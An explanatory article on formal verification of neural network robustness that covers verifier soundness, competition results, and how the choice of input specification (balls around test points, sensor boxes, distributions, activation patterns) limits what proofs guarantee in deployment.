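# Input assumptions in the formal verification of neural networks, and the limits of proved robustness guarantees

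## What does a proof of neural network robustness establish?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions. Engineers use it on hardware, security protocols and distributed software, and over roughly the past decade computer scientists have adapted it to neural networks, which are used in image recognition and many other applications. A network's behaviour comes from numerical parameters that training fits to examples, so nobody can tell from its code how it will respond to a new input. But a proof can cover every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has tried. The proof's value for a working system depends on which inputs the set contains.

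Engineers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and his co-authors showed that a network can do very well on this test and still misclassify images it had classified correctly, once their pixels are changed by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial chapter for Vehicle, a language for writing requirements on networks, gives the example of a handwritten 0 that a network classifies as a 5 after such a change. According to the tutorial, the experiment works on any data set and any network, however accurate.

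More testing cannot establish robustness, because an input can be changed slightly in too many ways to test them all. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. If each pixel can keep its brightness or move one step up or down, the image has up to 3^784 variants, a number with 375 digits. Tests can find a failure among them but cannot show that there is none. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that testing and simulation give no formal guarantees. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 46 studies, also treats testing alone as insufficient for learned systems.

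### Networks, specifications and local robustness

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of n numbers, such as pixel values, and returns a list of m numbers, such as one score per class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

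A specification is the formal statement to be proved. It consists of an assumption about the input (the precondition) and a requirement on the output (the postcondition). *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) states the verification problem for a network f as whether f(x) satisfies the postcondition for every input x that satisfies the precondition. A single input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition is a counterexample and refutes the claim.

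Some specifications come from the application. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, takes five measurements of the geometry and speed of two aircraft and returns one of five advisories. One of its specifications, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe it, requires that when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". For images nobody knows how to write down such a rule, since no formula in pixel values picks out the pictures of a pedestrian. Researchers therefore fall back on a property that needs no description of the content. Local robustness at a reference input x, with radius ε, is the statement:

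for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x).

The double bars denote the distance between two inputs. In the maximum norm, the usual choice, this is the largest difference in any one coordinate, so every pixel may change by up to ε independently of the rest. The property is local because it concerns one reference input, so each image needs its own proof. It also doesn't require the class to be correct, so a network that returned "cat" for every image would be perfectly robust. Kwiatkowska and Zhang guard against this by requiring the class to equal the true label of x, though that label may still be wrong for other inputs within the radius.

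### A proof by hand

A network with two inputs is small enough to verify on paper. Let its score be

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and let the class be "positive" if s > 0 and "negative" otherwise. At the reference point (1, 0.5) the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the class is positive. Does it stay positive when both inputs can move by up to 0.2?

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one step at a time. With ε = 0.2, x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7, so their sum lies between 1.1 and 1.9 and their difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.1 and 0.9. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing. The score is at least the smallest sum minus the largest difference, 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. This is above zero, which proves that the class is positive at all of the infinitely many points in the square.

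At ε = 0.3, the same steps show that the sum is at least 0.9 and the difference is between −0.1 and 1.1. ReLU turns the difference's range into 0 to 1.1. The lower bound on the score is therefore 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, which neither proves nor refutes robustness.

Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact minimum. The sum is always positive, so its ReLU has no effect. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the ReLU of the difference also has no effect, and the score simplifies to (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4 because x₂ is at least 0.2. Where x₁ < x₂, the ReLU of the difference is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. The true minimum over the square is therefore 0.4, so the network is robust at ε = 0.3 after all.

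The interval arithmetic bound is too loose because it treats the two neurons as independent, although they share an input. The sum reaches 0.9 only when x₁ = 0.7, and the difference reaches 1.1 only when x₁ = 1.3, so the method combines two values that cannot occur together. For this network, its lower bound on the score is 1 − 4ε, so it proves the property only for ε below 0.25, although the property holds for every ε below 0.5. At ε = 0.6 the property fails, and the point (1, −0.1), with a score of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, is a counterexample.

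Testing often misses errors near that limit, even in two dimensions. At ε = 0.51, the network misclassifies only a strip along the lower edge of the square, about 1% of its area. A hundred random tests would miss this strip more than one time in three.

### Soundness, completeness and the two kinds of verifier

Kwiatkowska and Zhang define a verification algorithm as sound if the property holds whenever the algorithm returns "true". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and the property fails whenever it returns "false". Interval arithmetic is sound because its limits always enclose the true range of the score, but the result at ε = 0.3 shows that it is incomplete. So when an incomplete method fails to prove a property, the failure is no evidence of a fault in the network.

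Exact solvers achieve completeness by splitting the problem into cases, as the earlier case analysis did. Every ReLU whose input can take either sign within the precondition doubles the number of cases, so k such neurons can produce 2^k cases, and networks for images may have thousands of such neurons. Bounding methods avoid this growth by computing an enclosure of the outputs, but they sometimes return "unknown".

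Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a family of methods that give tighter bounds than intervals by replacing an undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it and tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs. In the example at ε = 0.3, the line above the undecided ReLU rises from 0 at input −0.1 to 1.1 at input 1.1. Substituting that line for the ReLU gives s ≥ 0.35, which is a proof without any case split and is close to the exact bound of 0.4. The strongest current tools compute bounds of this sort, split into cases only where the bounds are inconclusive, and stop at a time limit, so a method that is complete in theory can still end without an answer.

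Results from the annual verification competition VNN-COMP show the difference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes results for SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that searched for counterexamples and otherwise relied on bounds alone. SuperSimple proved 54 of the ACAS Xu specifications, while the leading tools, which also split cases, proved 139. On a malware classifier, SuperSimple proved 120 and the leading tools proved 121, so case splitting added almost nothing there.

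Soundness matters more than completeness for anyone relying on the result, and it is harder to check from outside. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition has no comparable check for a claimed proof. The organisers award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, but they can catch a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, optimises from the most promising ones and may report the property as proved if it finds no violation; its author describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. It is an open question whether the proofs reported by another tool, ACT, are sound. ACT reported proofs for all 200 specifications on two small vision transformers, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, managed 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with adversarial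 examples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier.

Verifiers have bugs, like other programs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was built in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code, yet it incurred no penalty on any benchmark. That result is encouraging, but it comes from testing, and verifiers are meant to provide stronger guarantees than testing can. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate checker can confirm.

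### What verifiers can handle now

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams, 16 benchmarks in the main track and nine in a supplementary one. A year later, Ladner and colleagues reported eleven teams and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each made up of a network, a specification and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of these problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The table gives its results on a selection.

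| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights limited to ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
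| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Tools have become much faster on the ACAS Xu problems. When researchers first posed them, running times ranged from seconds to days and some runs never finished; three tools now solve all 186 in under two minutes each. VGG-16, in the bottom row, is by far the largest network in the table. α,β-CROWN proved every specification for it, but these range from changes to all 150,528 input values down to changes to a single pixel. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth of VGG-16's parameters, yet the winning tool failed to solve 77 of their 200 problems. Difficulty depends on the architecture and the size of the input set at least as much as on the parameter count.

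These success rates also don't represent ordinary images, because the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks left out cases that a basic bounding method could already prove. A fairer impression comes from a benchmark study that ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, using networks trained to make proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one such network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and for 66.0% the verifier also proved robustness to changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Across the six networks in the study, 5% of the attempts exceeded the 1,000-second time limit.

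Large language models are outside this range. The sentence classifier in the table is a small network that receives a 30-number summary of each sentence. A much larger language model produces the summary, and the proof does not cover that model. Newcomb and Ochoa list scaling to large and complex models among the field's persistent gaps, and list new techniques for language models as future work.

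### Proving and validating

Logicians write M ⊨ P for "the model M satisfies the property P". In the worked example M is the two-input network, and P is the statement that every point within 0.2 of (1, 0.5) gets a positive score. A longer form, E, M ⊨ P, names the environment E in which the system runs. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, use this scheme in slightly different letters and treat the adversary who perturbs the input as the environment. (A variant for learned systems, D, M ⊨ P, names a data distribution D, and some guarantees hold only with a stated probability under such a distribution.)

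In the example, the longer form moves the square from P to E. E becomes "the environment may supply any point within 0.2 of the reference", and P becomes just "the score is positive". The arithmetic is the same, but E now reads as a description of something outside the network, so it can be wrong.

Suppose the two inputs are sensor readings, and an engineer chose ε = 0.2 because the manufacturer promises errors no larger than that. The proof establishes that if both readings are within 0.2 of (1, 0.5), the class is positive. Checking that the readings do stay that close requires validation, which means gathering evidence that a formal model or specification fits the real situation. The engineer's validation would include calibrating the sensors and logging their errors in heat, in rain and after a year of wear. If a wet sensor causes the input to be (1, −0.1), the network will return "negative".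 The theorem remains true because that input lies outside the square, and neither a faster verifier nor a complete one would have prevented the mistake.

M needs validation as well. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers analyse a translation of the trained network into a standard file format, and often reason about exact real numbers where the running program rounds. The competition's organisers found that a counterexample very close to the boundary between two classes can be valid in one program that runs the network and invalid in another. Engineers can at least narrow this gap, because they can compare the network with its translation. They cannot check E this way. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that most applications have no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation, so whoever writes the precondition has to approximate them.

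## Which inputs does the proof cover?

An input specification describes the inputs for which someone claims a guarantee. It can be a set X, which serves as the precondition of the proof, or one or more probability distributions. If X is too small, the proof leaves out inputs that matter, and if it is too large, the property is often false or the verifier runs out of time. Specifications also differ in how much someone must know about the inputs to write them.

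### Balls around test points

Local robustness requires very little knowledge. Its input set is a ball around a reference input x, usually one from a test set:

X = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

The author needs only a labelled image and a radius small enough that the label stays correct.

This recipe does not tie the radius to the disturbances that occur in use. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark for networks that predict operating settings for a power grid. Its designers start from a pattern of electricity demand that the grid can meet and let demand vary around it. They concede that this variation does not exactly match physical laws, and they tuned its size by checking whether a standard attack could easily find a violation. That is a sensible way to build a hard test for verifiers, but it makes ε depend on how vulnerable the network is to attack rather than on how much demand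 fluctuates.

Coverage is a bigger problem. Boetius and Leue point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) that balls around known inputs cover the input space only sparsely, and that a network in use is highly likely to receive inputs far from all of them. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a ball of radius 2/255 excludes any image in which even one of them differs from the original by more than that, so a second photograph of the same cat would almost certainly fall outside the ball.

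### Certified accuracy

Each proof concerns one image, so researchers summarise many proofs in a single figure called certified accuracy. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test points that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness at ε. The 66.0% that α,β-CROWN reached on CIFAR-10 is a certified accuracy.

As it stands, this is a count over 10,000 particular pictures, and extending it to new ones takes a statistical argument. Suppose the test points are n independent draws from some distribution, and let p be the probability that a fresh draw would pass both checks. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed share, p̂, is off by t or more:

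P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 1,000 test points, t is 0.043, so the observed share is within about 4.3 percentage points of p at 95% confidence. With 10,000 test points, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points.

The inequality holds for any distribution, so it applies even to photographs, whose distribution nobody can write down. But the fresh draw must come from the same distribution as the test points. The test points must also be independent of each other, unlike consecutive frames of a video, and must not have been used to choose or tune the network.

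A benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers shows how much the source of the images can matter. Its designers trained the networks on German signs and also tested them on Belgian and Chinese ones, using only the classes that each data set shares with the German one. According to Ladner and colleagues, one network classified 96.5% of the German signs correctly, 88.2% of the Belgian and 81.5% of the Chinese. These are ordinary accuracies, which certified accuracy can never exceed. So a certified accuracy of 90% on German signs, however narrow the margin, would not have held for the Belgian or Chinese signs.

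Even when the distribution stays the same, p is only an average and does not identify which new images are robustly classified. To find out, an operator would have to run the verifier on each one. Because a new image comes without a label, the new proof would show only that the network gives nearby inputs the same class, not that the class is correct.

### Ranges of sensor readings

When the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can describe them directly. The usual form is a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit:

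X = {x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i}.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first built it as a lookup table from sensor measurements to advisories. The table took up more than 2 GB, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, whereas the networks that approximate it take up less than 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

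In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented an exact solver for ReLU networks and tested it on ten specifications for this system. The table gives the boxes for two of them, one in which an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and the broadest of the ten.

| Input | Intruder ahead and approaching | Broadest specification |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 0 to 60,760 |
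| Direction of the intruder (radians) | −0.06 to 0.06 | −3.14 to 3.14 |
| Intruder's heading relative to own (radians) | 3.10 to 3.14 | −3.14 to 3.14 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 980 to 1,200 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 960 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 |

Katz and colleagues proved that, for inputs in the smaller box, 42 of the networks never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advisory. The smaller box has about one forty-millionth of the volume of the larger one. This fraction is a poor measure of the proof's value, because volume does not determine how often such encounters occur, and although they may be rare, they are among the most dangerous. The solver ran out of time on the broadest specification, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large.

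A box in feet and radians has a practical advantage over a ball in pixel space, because engineers can read it, compare it with flight records, and judge whether a violation matters. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks violated a specification about a distant and much slower intruder. Later analysis judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the specification was at fault. A violation of another specification exposed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

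The same researchers also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points on one network. They proved it for a radius of 0.1 at three of the points and found a counterexample within 0.05 at another. They concluded that each point would need its own acceptable radius. The limits of a box, by contrast, come from a description of the encounter.

### Properties of the whole input space

Could a proof avoid the problem by covering every possible input? Global specifications attempt this. The most direct version of global robustness requires that

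class(x) = class(x′) for all x and x′ in the input domain with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ.

Boetius and Leue observe that if a network must assign the same class to any two inputs within δ of each other, it must give the same answer everywhere. One can get from any input to any other in steps no longer than δ, and none of those steps can change the class. Every useful classifier has a boundary between its classes, with very similar inputs on either side.

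Workable versions are weaker. One of them limits how fast the scores can change and leaves the class free to change at a boundary:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in the input domain.

This is Lipschitz continuity with constant K. Another version adds an output class that means "not robust here", which the network may return near decision boundaries or for meaningless noise.

All these properties compare two inputs, so running the network once cannot reveal a violation. Verifiers therefore combine two copies of the network, side by side, into one larger network. Katz and colleagues used this construction in 2017 but completed proofs only for small networks. Boetius and Leue add one auxiliary network that generates the input pairs and another that checks the outputs, so that general-purpose verifiers can process the combined network.

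The two-input network with score s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a global property of this kind. Depending on which ReLUs are active, its score equals 2x₂, x₁ + x₂, x₂ − x₁ or 0. If each input moves by at most ε, none of these expressions changes by more than 2ε, so the network is Lipschitz continuous with K = 2 for all real inputs. At the reference point (1, 0.5) the score is 1, so the class cannot change for any ε below 0.5. This limit is exact, and this time the proof requires no assumptions about the inputs.

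However, the property no longer refers to the correct answer. If a wet sensor turns a true reading of (1, 0.5) into (1, −0.1), the network's answer is wrong, yet the Lipschitz property still holds. As Boetius and Leue note, a local specification has a fixed reference point, which supplies the class that nearby inputs should receive, whereas a global one typically has no such point. To conclude that the network's answers are correct, one still has to know which inputs occur and what they mean.

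### A failure probability under one distribution

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, object to local robustness from two directions. It is too weak because it covers only the chosen points. It is also too strong for settings without an attacker, because one failure in the ball refutes it, however unlikely that input may be. They propose a probabilistic requirement. Let D be the distribution of the inputs, and draw x and x′ from it at random. The network is probabilistically robust if

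P( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k ‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here ε is the tolerated probability of failure, no longer a radius. The formula requires the Lipschitz condition to hold only for pairs of inputs that are close together, and only with high probability. It does not protect against an attacker, because an attacker does not pick inputs at random from D.

One can check the condition by drawing many pairs and counting the violations, but this takes a great many draws when violations are rare. Mangal and colleagues combine two techniques to reduce the number. They place two copies of the network side by side and work backwards from the outputs that violate the condition, using abstract interpretation. This method from program analysis replaces a complicated set of values with a simpler set that encloses it; interval arithmetic is an elementary case. The result is a collection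 of polyhedra, regions with flat faces, that together contain every violating pair and usually some harmless ones. Pairs outside the polyhedra therefore don't need to be checked.

Importance sampling then estimates how much of the enclosed region is harmful. The algorithm draws pairs from inside each polyhedron instead of from the whole of D, discards those more than δ apart and tests the rest. It weights the violations by the probability that D assigns to them, so that sampling only the enclosed region does not inflate the estimate. It then adds up the estimates and compares the total with ε.

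The two-input network shows how much this can improve the estimate. If x₁ is positive, the network returns "positive" exactly when x₂ is above zero. Suppose "positive" is always the right answer and x₂ follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. Zero lies 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the failure probability is 0.62%. A thousand ordinary draws would contain about six failures, and an estimate from them would typically be off by 40% of its value. Now suppose abstract interpretation has shown that all failures have x₂ ≤ 0.1, a region with a probability of 2.28%. Of a thousand draws from that region, about 27% fail. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.62% again, with a typical error of 5% of the value.

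The verdict still depends on a sampled estimate, so an unlucky sample could lead the algorithm to accept a network that fails more often than ε allows. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) call methods "probably sound" if their proofs are valid only with a preset probability. Their own method, which is sound, divides the input space into boxes and uses bounds on the network's output to classify each box as safe, unsafe or undecided. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on the failure probability, and adding that of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound.

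In the two-input example, suppose only the inputs with x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1 remain undecided. The failure probability then lies between 0.13% and 2.28%. If further splitting narrows the undecided strip to between −0.05 and 0.05, the limits become 0.30% and 1.22%. In an ACAS Xu case study, the method of Boetius and colleagues took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier sound tool.

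Such bounds are certain only if D is given. Boetius and colleagues describe using them, for example, to check whether a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants at no less than, say, 80% of the rate for advantaged ones. Both rates depend on who applies, so the same network may pass for one population of applicants and fail for another.

In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso acknowledge that the input distribution D is typically unknown and suggest approximating it from the available data. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, they also suggest using a standard distribution as a fallback. They think one can still learn something useful this way, but it isn't clear how much. A failure rate computed for a normal distribution limits the rate in operation only if someone can show that the normal distribution is close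 to the distribution of inputs in operation.

*Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues) represents the input distribution D with a generative model, which is a learned model that turns random numbers into realistic inputs. It then adds up the probability of the regions where its proof succeeds. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) instead requires the property to hold for every distribution in a set.

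Some robustness certificates include a probability that comes from noise the system adds, not from the inputs it receives in use. In randomized smoothing, the system classifies many copies of one input, with random noise added to each, and returns the most common class. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the noisy copies (more than half) falls in that class, the answer stays the same for every input within a Euclidean distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) of the original, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

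At the point (1, 0.5) with σ = 0.2, 99.38% of the noisy copies are positive, so the radius is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as for the failure rate of 0.62%, but here the user chooses σ and the system adds the noise, so the distribution is correct by construction. In practice the system estimates p by sampling, and the stated confidence refers to those draws of noise. The certificate is still local to a single reference input.

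### What a shifted sensor does to the guarantee

Suppose an engineer proves that the two-input network returns "positive" whenever x₁ is between 0.6 and 1.4 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.9. The proof is correct because the lowest score in this box is 0.2. During development, the readings of x₂ are spread evenly over the whole range, and the network never fails.

Then the second sensor develops a bias and reads 0.2 too low. The situations the network has to judge are the same as before, but the sensor's readings are now spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.7. One eighth of them fall between −0.1 and 0, so the network gets 12.5% of its inputs wrong.

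A probabilistic guarantee can have the same problem. When x₂ is normally distributed with mean 0.5, the failure rate is 0.62%. The same bias lowers the mean to 0.3, which is 1.5 standard deviations above zero, and raises the failure rate to 6.7%, almost eleven times as high. The table compares the four cases, and x₁ stays within its limits in all of them.

| Readings of x₂ in use | Outside the proved box | Misclassified |
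|---|---|---|
| Even, 0.1 to 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Even, −0.1 to 0.7 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Normal, mean 0.5 | 4.6% | 0.62% |
| Normal, mean 0.3 | 16% | 6.7% |

Both guarantees remain true after the shift, because neither the network nor the specification has changed, but the shift changes how much can be inferred from them about the system in use.

The table also shows how to get from a proof over a set to a failure rate. Since the network makes no mistakes inside the box X, it can fail only on inputs outside it:

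P(failure) ≤ P(x is not in X).

The middle column of the table gives the probability on the right. An engineer can estimate it by logging readings in operation, but not by analysing the network.

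## How well do verified inputs match real ones?

For images, researchers usually verify networks over balls around test points, knowing that these balls are a substitute for the full set of inputs they want to cover. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) write that they would ideally verify a property for all "reasonable" inputs, but that this set is hard to define in most applications, such as recognising handwritten digits. They use balls around test points instead, because test points are valid samples and inputs close to them should also be reasonable.

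That argument gives some reason to think that the verified inputs are reasonable, but a guarantee for a system in use needs the converse, that the reasonable inputs are verified. The verified inputs could all be reasonable and still be only a minute fraction of the reasonable inputs.

Proofs at test points may still indirectly indicate how a network behaves on other inputs. Qin and colleagues trained two networks to predict the next state of a damped pendulum. Friction drains energy from the pendulum, so a predicted state should never have more energy than the current one. The two networks had similar accuracy on test data, but the verifier proved the energy requirement in the neighbourhoods of 64% of the test points for one network and only 35% for the other. Over a simulated run of 200 steps, the first network's pendulum stayed much closer to the true motion and came to rest, while the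 second's kept swinging. The comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the first was trained with a penalty for violating energy conservation, so its better long-run behaviour is not very surprising. The result supports using the share of test points with proofs to compare networks, but it doesn't show how often either network will fail.

### Data as specification

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) call the usual practice "data as specification", because it defines correct behaviour only by labelled examples and the small neighbourhoods around them. They consider such a specification overfitted, like a model that has learned little beyond its training examples.

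MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. A comparison of every two images with the same label found that, for every digit, even the closest pair was well over 0.05 apart in the maximum norm, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, so a ball of that radius around one image contains no other image of the same digit. Proving robustness at this radius around all 60,000 training images would therefore not cover a single test image.

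A larger radius would not solve the problem, because the property becomes false before the ball reaches the next image. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 and the training image closest to it. An adversarial example that the network classifies as an 8 is 0.2 away from the training image, and the test image is much further away. Any ball around the training image that included the test image would therefore also include the adversarial example, so no sound verifier could prove the network robust within that ball.

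These distances are large partly because the maximum norm records only the largest change in any pixel. Two nearly identical digits count as far apart if the edge of a stroke is one pixel further left in one of them. The distances therefore don't imply that networks handle new digits badly. A network may classify almost all of them correctly, but the proofs are not evidence that it does.

### Activation patterns

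As a remedy, Geng and colleagues describe a class of inputs by the network's internal response to them. A ReLU neuron is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise, and two images of the same digit may activate nearly the same neurons even when their pixels differ greatly. A neural activation pattern requires some neurons to be active and others to be inactive, and leaves the rest free.

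To find a pattern for the digit 1, they run all the training images of a 1 through the network and count how often each neuron is active. With a threshold δ of 0.99, a neuron joins list A if it is active for at least 99% of the images, and list D if it is active for at most 1%. The pattern then defines an input set:

X = {x : every neuron in A is active and every neuron in D is inactive}.

A verifier tries to prove that the network assigns the class 1 to every input in X.

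In the two-input network with score s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the first neuron is active and the second is inactive at the point (0.5, 1). Every input with this activation pattern satisfies x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂. Its score is x₁ + x₂, so the network classifies it as positive. This proof covers an unbounded wedge, whereas a ball around (0.5, 1) must have a radius below 0.75 to contain only positive inputs. At the point (1, 0.5), both neurons are active and the class is also positive. However, the point (1, −0.1) has the same pattern, and the network classifies it as negative. A pattern therefore only suggests an input set, and the verifier still has to check it.

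A lower threshold δ puts more neurons on the lists, so fewer inputs fit. The table shows the totals of the counts that Geng and colleagues give for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

| Threshold δ | Images of a 1 that fit the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Images that fit the pattern for their own digit (of 10,000) | Fits to the pattern for another digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 9,749 | 208 |
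| 0.99 | 959 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 1.00 the patterns are so broad that the researchers could construct inputs that fit the patterns of any two digits at once. At δ = 0.99 they proved that no input fits two patterns, and that the network assigns class 1 to every possible input that fits the pattern for 1. This pattern fits 84% of the test images of a 1, compared with 0% for the balls. Images of a 1 resemble each other much more than images of other digits do, and across all ten digits the share that fits at this threshold is 78%.

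Geng and colleagues also combine patterns with balls. They took seven MNIST images from the competition that were known not to be robust at the radius in question. When they also required inputs to fit the pattern at δ = 0.99, the verifier proved all seven robust at a radius of 0.05 and six of them at 0.3. The gain is smaller than it looks, because the network still misclassifies the adversarial examples. These no longer count as counterexamples because they do not fit the pattern, but an attacker can still use them.

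In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to enlarge the sets by removing unnecessary neurons from the lists. Their simplest algorithm starts with the full pattern, removes one neuron from it at a time and calls the verifier after each removal. If the proof fails, it puts the neuron back. This can take one call per neuron, so they also developed faster versions that remove neurons in random groups or use adversarial examples to guess which neurons matter.

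They illustrate the gain on one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, in the region where the advisory for a head-on encounter is a weak left turn. Balls around three reference points cover 4% of this region, and a pattern shared by the three points covers 11%. A pattern learned from the whole region covers 26%, which rises to 32% after they remove unnecessary neurons. This still leaves two thirds of the region uncovered. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could estimate which neurons matter, but verifying the resulting patterns was impractical.

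### When the network helps to write its own specification

A specification should be independent of the system it checks, but an activation pattern depends on the network being verified. Suppose a network has learned to read a 7 with a very short crossbar as a 1. Because of this mistake, such images activate the neurons typical of a 1 and fit the pattern for 1, so the verifier proves that the network classifies all of them as 1.

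Geng and colleagues (2022) show a real example, a test image labelled 7 that fits their verified pattern for 1, although their count at δ = 0.99 lists no such image for this digit. They treat it as a sign that the labels are imperfect. They may be right about this image, which could pass for either digit, but someone has to look at it to judge whether the label or the network is wrong, because the proof cannot settle that.

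For a single new image, a verified pattern adds little, since running the network already shows its answer. An operator wants to know whether that answer is correct, and the evidence for that is statistical. All 959 test images that fit the pattern for 1 at δ = 0.99 were labelled 1. This is a good record, but it comes from a labelled sample, not the proof, and applies only to images from a similar source.

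Geng and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that writing a proper specification over pixels by hand is no easier than programming the classifier without machine learning. The labels also help determine each pattern, since it comes from training images of a single class. The specification therefore doesn't come entirely from the network, but it still isn't an independent check on it.

Learning the specification from labelled data alone avoids this dependence. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) does this for computer systems with a learned component, such as video streaming services that choose the picture quality. According to Jin and colleagues, the specifications experts have written by hand for such systems leave large parts of the input space unverified. Their method fits a decision tree to labelled data to divide the inputs into boxes with similar labels, then derives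 the permitted outputs for each box from the labels inside it.

They then use separate data to measure coverage, by counting the points that fall into no box, and accuracy, by counting the points that fall into a box but violate its output limits. Across four applications, their specifications scored up to 53% higher than the experts' on a measure that combines the two.

Jin and colleagues also certify each box with Hoeffding's inequality. With 50,000 data points, a box's measured accuracy should exceed its true accuracy by no more than 0.55 percentage points, at 95% confidence. This accuracy can hide errors in small boxes, because they count errors as a share of all the data, not just the data in the box. A box that contains 0.5% of the points would score 99.5% even if every label in it contradicted the specification. They also derive the boxes from the same data they use to certify them,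 whereas the inequality assumes a specification chosen beforehand.

### How much robustness varies between inputs

Proving robustness at many sampled points does not prove it for the points in between. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a classifier on real-valued inputs is not locally robust on the boundary between two classes, however small the radius.

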